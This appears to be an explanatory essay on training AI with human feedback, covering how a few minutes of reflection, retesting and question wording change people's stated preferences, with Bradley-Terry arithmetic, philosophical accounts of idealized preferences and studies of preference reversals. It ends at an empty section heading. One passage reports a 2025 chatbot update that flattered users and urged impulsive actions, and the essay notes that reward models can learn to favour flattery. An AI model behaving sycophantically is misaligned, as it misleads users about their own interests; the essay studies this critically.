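# How Much a Few Minutes of Reflection Changes Stated Preferences, and What That Means for Training AI on Human Feedback

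## What are stated preferences, reflective preferences and AI feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, mostly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their answers. People compare or score answers, and engineers fit a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot further so that it is more likely to write answers the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the subject, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and control theory. RLHF rests on the hope that people's judgments of answers show what they value.

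But a judgment can depend on how long someone spends on it. Suppose a paid rater is comparing two chatbot answers to someone who wants to leave a steady job to open a café and asks what the chatbot thinks. Answer A calls the plan brave and lists five cheerful first steps. Answer B also likes the idea, but points out that the savings mentioned in the prompt would cover about four months' rent, and suggests working weekends in someone else's café first. The rater skims both, prefers A and clicks on it after thirty seconds, and only that click goes into the training data. With five minutes to think, the same rater would notice that A never mentions money, and would pick B.

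### From a click to a trained model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version of the method into four steps.

1. Raters judge the model's outputs. Most often they see two answers side by side and pick one, sometimes on a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". They may also score a single answer or give it a thumbs-up. Each recorded judgment is a feedback label.
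2. If several people judged the same answers, the developers combine their labels, for instance by majority vote.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number for any answer to any prompt.
4. The chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

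Because of step 4, one careless click matters beyond the café example. The reward model scores answers that no rater ever sees, so any pattern it learned from the labels, such as giving higher scores to advice that praises the asker, spreads to other prompts. Direct preference optimization, an increasingly popular alternative, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it needs the same labels.

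Step 1 discards much of what the rater thought. In its early work on chatbots, Anthropic recorded comparisons on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that it then reduced them to a binary choice for training. A slight preference for A therefore got the same label as a strong one. The label also shows only that the rater chose A over B, and both responses may be poor.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

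Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises toward 1 as A's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

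Suppose 100 raters compare the two café answers and 60 choose A. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which is done by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen answer). If p is the model's probability for A, that average is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives exp(−(r_A − r_B)) = 0.4/0.6, so the gap r_A − r_B is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If 90 raters had chosen A, the gap would be about 2.20. A real reward model fits many pairs at once and won't match these values exactly, but they are the targets for each pair.

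The formula would give the same gap of 0.41 for very different groups of people. Perhaps 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. Perhaps all 100 waver, and each would choose A six times out of ten. Or perhaps 20 people firmly prefer A, while the other 80 have no view and choose at random, which adds 40 more votes for A. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They object to grouping that person with people who have no opinion, whose answers are called non-attitudes, or with people whose choices shift with surface wording or the order of presentation.

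A second problem is that the formula allows only random errors. With two options, Bradley-Terry is a special case of what AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing what is best for them. In between, they make random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from their best choice in systematic ways, which random noise cannot describe. Hiring more raters averages out random mistakes and recovers the answer that most would stand by, but if most raters lean toward the flattering answer in their first half-minute, hiring more only measures that lean more precisely.

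### Which signals developers use

Paid human comparisons remain a large part of the supply of preference data. Professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and Lambert estimates that a single human label costs from about $1 to more than $10 as of 2026. The leading laboratories guard this data as a competitive advantage, so nobody outside them knows the exact balance between human and AI labels in their latest models.

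Ordinary users supply a second signal when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it has already produced something close to the café case. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term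 feedback". The episode is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much reflection would have changed users' ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once and does not report asking the people who pressed thumbs-up whether they still stood by their ratings.

The third signal comes from AI judges. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, then decides which answer fits the principle better. Developers also have AI judges grade answers against rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt. An AI label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but have hidden biases. The bias in human labels must be low only by comparison, because Lambert's book also lists flattery among the biases that human raters pass on to models.

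Written rules move part of the human judgment from the rater to the people who draft the rules, who can spend more than thirty seconds on a decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document of intended behaviour that serves as a target for training. The document includes text from dozens of contributors and a default against sycophancy. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), goes further by explicitly appealing to reflection. It says it is acceptable for users to rely on Claude in ways that "a person would endorse on reflection", and it separates a user's immediate desires from their final goals and wellbeing. Applying this standard still requires a person or a model to guess what the user would endorse.

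### How long a judgment takes

How long raters take depends on the material and the instructions. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds (about seven minutes) for a simple A-or-B ranking of two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which concerns legal work with some documents of over 100 pages, asked raters to stop at 20 minutes even if they felt they needed more. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) gave its evaluators two minutes per response to imitate users who judge in a hurry. These timings all come from research studies. Commercial practice may differ, and Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline.

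### Four kinds of preference

According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), human judgments in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. If that is right, decades of research on how people answer surveys and choose between options is directly relevant to AI training. We need to distinguish some terms to discuss that research, and the café rater example can illustrate all of them.

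A **stated preference**, such as the click on A, is what a person says they prefer when asked to choose, rate, rank or name a price.

A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent, instead of recalling it from memory. The rater had probably never considered how a chatbot should talk to would-be café owners, and came to prefer A because its warmth stood out when the two answers appeared. A rater with a long-held view that business advice must deal with money would have relied on that view, and might have clicked on B just as fast. "Constructed" describes where an answer came from, not how quickly it was given or whether it is fake. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such answers as partial information about what a person cares about, which may not hold in a new context.

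A **reflective preference** is the preference a person reports after actually reflecting. If the rater does get five minutes and then picks B, that is a reflective preference for B. It is still a stated preference, and quite possibly still a constructed one, though constructed from more material. Here, short reflection means anything from a minute to an hour, and overnight reflection means a night's sleep between two answers.

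An **idealized preference** is the preference a person would have with full information, sound reasoning and enough time. For the rater, this would mean knowing the rent, the local trade, how often new cafés fail and what the asker already understood. The rater might then prefer B, or might prefer A if the asker had already gone through the numbers with an accountant and wanted encouragement. Nobody can observe an idealized preference directly, and philosophers disagree about how to specify it. The phrase "would endorse on reflection" in Claude's constitution is ambiguous between the last two terms. It could mean what people do say after thinking or what they would say if they thought well.

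The value of reflection also depends on why the rater is consulted. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, or hold a share of authority over how the system behaves, as representatives of the public. If raters are standing in for the designers, five minutes of thought is useful only when it brings them closer to what the designers would have said. If they are supplying evidence, they should think for as long as thinking makes the evidence more accurate. The case of authority is harder. These raters' answers count because of who they are, so it is unclear which answer to use when they give a different one after reflection.

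### Two questions for the evidence

Some people change their answers when asked the same question again, even without being prompted to reflect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days with their first answers hidden. They were not asked to think harder, yet they chose the same side in only 68.0% of 75 cases. To show that short reflection changes answers, a study must therefore find that more answers change after reflection than when the question is simply repeated, a share known as the retest baseline.

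The count also needs to separate changes in individuals' answers from changes in the group's result. In the earlier example, 100 raters split 60 to 40 for A. If 25 of A's supporters move to B after five minutes and 5 of B's move to A, the gross change is the 30 people who changed their answer. The net change is the 20-point shift in the group's result, to 40 for A and 60 for B. The reward gap goes from 0.41 to −0.41, so training would now favour answers like B. If 20 people moved in each direction instead, the gross change would be larger, at 40 people, but the reward gap would stay at 0.41.

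The other question is whether the new answers are better, meaning closer to the idealized preference. A rater who switches from A to B may have noticed the missing money. But the rater may instead have decided that a serious person ought to prefer the sober answer, or may have grown bored and doubted a good first impression. The switch looks the same in the data in all three cases. If reflection changes answers without improving them, paying raters to think for five minutes only makes the labels different and more expensive. Because the idealized preference can't be observed directly, researchers can only look for indirect signs of improvement, and people disagree about which signs should count.

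## What would show that reflection moved someone toward their idealized preferences?

Nobody can observe an idealized preference, but philosophers have tried to define it. Their definitions differ on whether thinking longer always brings a person closer to the ideal, which matters for training AI on human feedback.

### Five accounts of the ideal

In 1979, the moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that people could test a desire through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they might make a difference, without anyone adding value judgments. Brandt considered a desire rational if it survived this process.

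*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) uses a similar idea to define what is good for a person. It compares an actual person, A, with A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to reach a goal. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

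Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, wants for A, because what A+ wants for itself may be no use to A. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the forum author crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of looking up when a film starts. A fully informed person already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but an ordinary person who wants to see the film should.

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium depends less on new facts. A person works back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit together. The café rater might start from the principle that good advice deals with money. They then imagine a widower who has the money and asks about the café he had planned with his wife, decide that encouragement is the better answer for him, and narrow the principle. The rater has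 learned nothing new about cafés, but their views now fit together better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a way to decide what a very powerful AI should aim at. This volition is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and it covers only the matters on which people's extrapolated wishes converge. In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI models how this person makes decisions, separates their ultimate wants from their beliefs, replaces the false belief and runs the decision again, which produces a wish for water.

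Stuart Armstrong, also an AI safety researcher, defines preferences in a way that stays much closer to people as they are. Armstrong imagines a hypothetical intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes someone picture a situation and judge one version of it better than another. That judgment is the preference. The intervention should be short, and the first the person has had in perhaps a week, so that it brings out their values without changing them. Nobody could try every possible intervention on a real person, so an AI would have to estimate the reactions. Armstrong expects some reactions to contradict each other, because wording and timing affect what comes to mind, and leaves the contradictions for a later step.

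Under Armstrong's account, the rater's choices of A after thirty seconds and B after five minutes are both evidence about their values, and B doesn't automatically take priority. Under Railton's account, B is closer to the ideal if the rater took another relevant fact into account during the extra minutes, but not if they only grew bored with A.

### Is there a single endpoint?

Railton's definition needs A+, the idealized version of a person, to have a reasonably definite set of wants. David Sobel argued in 1994 that this is doubtful. People have to live some kinds of life to judge them, and living one kind can spoil their ability to judge another, so the verdict may depend on which life A+ tries first. Wiping A+'s memory after each life doesn't clearly help, because once the memories come back, remembering a life from a very different outlook may be quite unlike living it. Sobel also pointed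 out that a person's outlook changes over the years, so there is a different A+ for each moment, and these may give conflicting advice.

The order in which a rater notices facts could matter within five minutes too. If the rater first notices that the asker has been planning the café for nine years, the fact that the savings cover four months' rent may look like a detail to sort out. If the rater notices the rent first, the nine years may look like stubbornness. One way to get from A to A+ is to add up many small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on what the person wants. Railton admits in a footnote that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

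Connie Rosati raised another worry in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review: the advisor may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. Someone without empathy might not care what an empathetic advisor recommends, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order what a chocolate-obsessed version of them would pick. Rosati also doubted that one personality could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness and still prefer one of them. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that the arguments apply only to advisors who know everything. They might not apply to an advisor who knows as much as the actual person could know. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that the advisor can start from the person's ideals about whom to become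 as well as their present desires.

Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, had long treated idealized values as a best guess about what ethics is. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he worries that the idea is circular, because deciding which changes to a person count as improvements already draws on values. Different decisions may also lead to different ideal selves. And he finds it strangely passive to always be trying to work out what an ideal self would want, because at some point people have to decide who to be. He keeps a modest version of the idea, in which people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value and can choose how much authority to give to what they would think after some process.

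In reply to the problem of conflicting voices, crazy88 and the co-author follow an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's and suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. This also avoids the memory wiping, but it may not deal with another of Sobel's objections, that a perfected advisor might judge a person living an ordinary life better off dead. One commenter asks why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as a full solution to conflicts between people. crazy88 and the co-author respond to such gaps by saying that extrapolated volition is a method for finding out roughly what people value, so it can tolerate errors that would make a definition fail. Sobel's argument does seem to require a judge who never errs, and *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post reconstructing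 the argument, picks out that premise as the one to reject.

The same post quotes an objection by David Enoch that applies to raters. He asks why, if wanting something is what makes it good, we should prefer the wants of an improved self. His analogy is charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, whether business advice is sound doesn't depend on what a rater thinks of it, so better conditions for judging should make the rater's evidence better. Enoch's question is harder to answer for raters whose choices count because they represent the public.

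The dispute about endpoints matters less when a short reflection only corrects a mistake. Lonnie, the person with the bleach and the rater who missed the money each need one correction, and even Carlsmith's modest version lets us call that an improvement. But five minutes of thought might instead change how much a rater cares about kindness compared with candour, and these accounts don't agree on whether that is an improvement.

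### How often answers change without reflection

Whichever account is right, researchers first need a retest baseline, meaning how often people change their answers when simply asked again. Two related studies measured this for moral questions.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped left to right and their features listed in a new order to make the repeats harder to spot. The researchers ran the experiment twice and kept only people who had answered at least half the questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits the first time and 52 of 82 the second.

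They measured instability as the share of a person's answers that differed from that person's most frequent choice. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, it was 1% or less. On controversial pairs, it was around 10–18% according to their abstract, but the averages they list for individual pairs range from about 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger experiment never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

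Haste doesn't seem to be why people's answers changed. On the controversial pairs in the larger experiment, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each feature, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, and used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, and this closeness was a better predictor than haste.

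Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were on average about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The patients now had eight features, including child dependents and past violent crimes. The repeated pairs ranged from the easiest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four favoured each. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was lowest on the easiest pairs. People who considered more features gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer to answer, though to a smaller extent.

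People with unstable answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and found that models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They then compared 153 people who were relatively unstable, both in their repeated answers and in these fitted models, with 147 who were relatively stable in both. A Bradley-Terry model trained separately on each person's answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, though that model did worse for both groups. Predictions for unstable people also tended to get worse over time, with a model trained on one session making more errors on later questions in three of four tests.

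To serve as retest baselines, these instability figures must be converted into the share of answers that change between two askings, which can be up to twice the instability. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%, but two of those ten answers drawn at random differ 36% of the time. By that measure, the ten raters of AI answers who changed their choice in 32% of cases after three days were not unusually inconsistent for people making hard comparisons.

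### Correcting for noise

Suppose 10% of answers change in a control group that just answers twice, and 16% change in a group that reflects before answering again. The 6-point difference isn't the share of people who changed their minds, because errors can hide real changes as well as create false ones. For example, someone who has moved from A to B may click on A again by mistake.

A simple model takes account of this. Let each person have an underlying preference for A or B, and let e be the chance that any one answer misreports it, independently each time. If the preference stays the same, the two answers differ only when exactly one is an error. For the control group, then,

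2e(1 − e) = 0.10

which gives e ≈ 0.053. Now let s be the share of people who truly switch during reflection. Their two answers differ unless exactly one is an error, so they differ 90% of the time. If reflection leaves the error rate as it was,

0.10(1 − s) + 0.90s = 0.16

and s = 0.06/0.80, or 7.5%.

But reflection may also make people answer more carefully. If it removes all error from the second answer, people who keep their preference give different answers only when the first one was a mistake. Then

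0.053(1 − s) + 0.947s = 0.16

and s is about 12%. Or the exercise may tire people. If the error rate on the second answer rose from 5.3% to 12%, errors alone would produce the whole 16%, without a single change of mind. Asking the reflecting group a third time, again after reflection, would help to separate these cases by showing how often two reflective answers disagree.

This arithmetic requires the control group. Its members should see the same pairs, with the same gap between answers, but get no prompt to reflect. Researchers can't take the baseline from another study, because even within the kidney experiments it depended heavily on the pair. The groups also have to be fairly large. With the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing a true rate of 10% from one of 16% takes about 490 people in each group. The model spreads errors evenly across pairs and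 people, but in the kidney studies they clustered in close calls and in particular people. A careful analysis would therefore estimate error rates separately for easy and hard pairs.

### Gross and net change

The same number of switches can leave a reward model unchanged or reverse which answer it scores higher. In the example of 100 raters who split 60 to 40 for A, 24 might change their minds. If 12 switch in each direction, the reward gap stays at 0.41. If all 24 move from A to B, the split becomes 36 to 64 and the gap becomes ln(36/64), or −0.58.

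Random error mostly makes similar numbers of people switch in each direction. In the model above, where 10% of answers change when people are simply asked again, about five people in 100 switch each way, even though more of the 100 prefer A. A large net shift is therefore harder to explain by random error than a high rate of switching. A study still needs a control group, because people might like a warm answer less on a second reading whether or not they reflect.

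Reflection could still be useful if the net change were zero. All 24 raters in the balanced case may have corrected a mistake. If they did, a chatbot that adapts to individual users should change how it treats each of them.

### Signs that a new answer is better

A smaller framing effect would be one observable sign of improvement. If a rater picks whichever answer is on the left, swapping the answers changes the choice, so the two choices can't both match the rater's idealized preference. Reflection that weakens this habit removes some error. But a smaller framing effect doesn't prove that the rater's choices are right, because a rater who always picks the shorter answer is also unaffected by position and could be wrong every time.

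The same crude rule would do well on a test of consistency, such as whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Consistency was hard to interpret in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study. The most stable participants began with relatively simple decision rules, and over the sessions they relied more and more on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really valued, or they may have been tired and cutting corners. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which. When participants described how they had decided, those with stable answers tended to list more features as important than their choices reflected.

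Stability over time rules out some passing moods but not lasting mistakes. Lonnie, for example, might crave milk all week. People may also stick to an answer because they remember giving it, or because they have since thought up reasons for what began as a guess. And someone whose values have truly changed will look unstable.

Researchers can also ask people whether they endorse the revision, which comes closest to the constitution's phrase "would endorse on reflection". The timing and wording of the question matter. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment, participants had to confirm every choice in a window. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on controversial pairs where 12–14% of their answers went against their usual choice, so an immediate request for confirmation detects very little. A better test might show people both of their answers later, without saying which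 came after reflection, and ask which they stand by. But this would be another round of reflection, and Railton warns that merely reflecting on preferences tends to change the ones people express.

Another sign is that raters' choices move toward those of better-informed people, such as café owners and accountants. The raters may have noticed what those people know. Railton observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. But experts can have different aims from the person asking, and Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, raises the possibility that even idealized advisors would rank the same options differently. Closer agreement with experts is therefore stronger evidence of improvement when raters judge whether the savings will last than when they judge how gently to raise the subject.

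The remaining test is what people later do and whether they regret it. Railton expects people to be more satisfied when they act on wants that match their interests. In his example, Tad, a traveller in the same state as Lonnie, drinks clear fluids and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. This evidence comes from outside the survey, so a rater can't produce it just by answering consistently. It can still mislead, since a café opened on bad advice may succeed through luck. Regret can also fail to show which choice was the mistake. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single, so they would regret either choice. The test is also harder to run on AI feedback, because the paid rater never opens the café. Researchers would have to find and ask the person who took the advice.

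## How much do stated preferences depend on the way the question is asked?

People change some of their answers when the same question simply comes round again. They also change them, more predictably, when someone asks for the same preference in a different way. The best-studied case involves two bets:

- The safer bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

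The two bets are worth almost the same on average, about $3.86 and $3.85 per play. Many people pick the safer bet when choosing which one to play, but most of those same people put a higher price on the riskier bet. This is called a preference reversal, in which the way the question is asked changes which option a person prefers.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this result before running the experiment. Their earlier work suggested that people look mainly at the chances when they choose between bets and at the prizes when they price one, so they paired bets that had a better chance of winning with bets that had a larger prize. In their first experiment, 173 male students chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which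 they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the other one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never priced the safer bet higher after choosing the one with the larger prize.

Those bets were imaginary, but in a third experiment 14 students played for real money. A roulette wheel decided the outcomes and also set an offer for each bet. If the offer at least matched the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise the student played it. Students gained nothing by exaggerating their prices, because a student who asked too much would sometimes miss an offer he would have liked. They still reversed their preferences often, even though the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and asked for a careful final one.

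Economists suspected that the psychologists had done something wrong. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered many possible explanations, including that people had too little money at stake to think properly and that the experimenters were psychologists. People still reversed their preferences, and did so more often when their earnings depended on their answers.

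| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, then priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, then priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, fixed payment | 56% | about 10% |
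| Grether and Plott, payment depends on answers | 70% | 13% |

Each percentage is out of all choices of that bet, so in the first row, 83% of the choices of the safer bet led to a reversal.

Reversals can cost money. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who chose the safer of the two bets above three times out of three. His final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he says he would rather play, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. He would have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the seller could start again.

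### Why people overprice the riskier bet

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that because a price is an amount of money, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. The safer bet needs only a small adjustment from $4, but the riskier bet needs a very large one from $16, and people stop adjusting too early. When people choose between the two bets, they have no such starting point.

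Their second experiment supports this. Across 49 pairs of bets, the riskier bet's prize ranged from slightly larger than the safer bet's to many times larger. The larger the ratio, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in how much each bet could lose strongly affected choices but did not affect prices. One student in the third experiment defended his price for a bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that he had only 7 chances in 36 of winning, he admitted he "wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29" when he set the price.

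Another possible explanation was that people's preferences really are circular. Someone might prefer the riskier bet to $3.85 in cash, the cash to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. Their prices and choices would then both be accurate. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested this by adding a sure sum of money to the options. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.70 and the riskier one at $5.50, and is then offered $3.85 in cash against each bet. If they take the cash over the riskier bet, they overpriced that bet, because they had said it was worth $5.50. If they take the safer bet over the cash, they underpriced the safer bet. Only someone who takes the riskier bet over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet, has circular preferences.

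About two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the riskier bet alone, and only about a tenth came from circular preferences. Tversky and colleagues attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that a feature of an option counts for more when people answer in the same units as that feature. They found the same pattern with delayed payments, where people mostly chose a smaller, earlier payment over a larger, later one but put a higher cash price on the larger one.

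### Could random error explain it?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to explain their results by errors alone. Their model assumes that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and misreports their preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. Solving for p(1 − p) from the frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price gives 0.295 in the first experiment. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

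This model assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rate, however close the bets seem to them. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the riskier bet. If their choices are very noisy and their prices are less noisy, 45% might choose the safer bet while only 10% price it higher. The two figures look contradictory but come from the same preferences. If errors are symmetric and preferences are spread evenly around their average, though, we shouldn't see most people choose one bet while most people price the other higher.

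O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. It rules out stable preferences in only 20% of them, while the usual test, which checks whether choices and prices give equal shares, finds a significant difference in 67%. Even Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment isn't decisive by the stricter standard, because only 51% of choices were for the safer bet. The students might have mostly preferred the riskier bet and chosen nearly at random, but their ratings of how strongly they preferred the bet they chose make this hard to believe. Most never used the lowest rating, and the ratings were as high on reversals as on consistent answers.

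A later experiment dealt with the problem by asking each question repeatedly. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, gave 184 people a safer bet (an 80% chance of £12) and a riskier one (a 25% chance of £50). People chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and various sure amounts of money, four times per amount, so the researchers could work out the amount at which each person was equally likely to take the bet or the money. Finally, people valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider.

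When Loomes and Pogrebna used the values inferred from choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the same people's direct valuations, 118 reversed, all but one in the usual direction. On average, people valued the riskier bet at £18.32 with the slider, but their choices implied £6.55. The figures for the safer bet were £8.87 and £8.18. Eighty-five people valued the riskier bet at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, but chose the safer bet all eight times.

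Symmetric error can't produce that result. Carelessness with the slider doesn't explain it either, because people who put a high value on one risky bet tended to put a high value on another (a rank correlation of 0.915). But their slider values for a risky bet were only weakly correlated with the values implied by their choices for the same bet (0.165). People had two fairly stable ways of answering that disagreed, so repeating the same question wouldn't have revealed the problem.

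O'Donoghue and colleagues also found widespread instability once they had data linking each person's choices to their prices. Under stronger assumptions about how preferences and errors are distributed, they rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. But choices were more cautious than prices in only about half of the sets, so the usual account, that people are more cautious when choosing, looks too simple.

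Errors can also lean in one direction. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that people have one set of preferences but struggle to compare options that differ in several ways at once. The safer bet is much like cash, so it is easy to price. The riskier one is harder to compare with cash, and when people are unsure, their valuations drift toward the middle of the price range they are shown. In their experiments, the overall reversal disappeared when people stated values as chances of winning a prize instead of as money. Scale compatibility also predicts this, so the result doesn't settle which account is right. Collins and James (2015) combine the response scale with random variation in choice. Which account is right matters for reflection, because more time might help if the comparison is hard, but if pricing draws attention to the prize, people could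 spend the extra time thinking about the prize.

### Changing only the words

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by changing a question's wording or presentation but not its substance. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the first. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

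Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the certain programme would score 0.94 higher than the gamble based on the first group's choices, and 1.27 lower based on the second group's.

The effect is real but probably smaller than first reported. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found a standardized difference between the two wordings of about 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. A difference of 0.60 would mean that roughly 63% of people chose the certain programme under one wording and 37% under the other.

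Researchers also disagree about whether the substance stays the same when the wording changes. David Mandel pointed out in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the first programme better than one in which 400 die. The effect vanished in his experiment when he wrote "exactly 200". Other researchers have clarified the wording and still found an effect, so this reading probably explains at most part of it.

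Query theory is one account of how framing works. Composto, Duncan and colleagues describe it in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* as a theory of how people construct preferences through attention and memory. In this account, people ask themselves a series of questions, and the first brings up more thoughts than later ones. "Saved" might first bring up reasons to protect the 200, and "die" reasons to avoid a certain 400 deaths. If so, extra minutes would help most when they make people start over with the reasons for the other option.

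### One option at a time, and arbitrary prices

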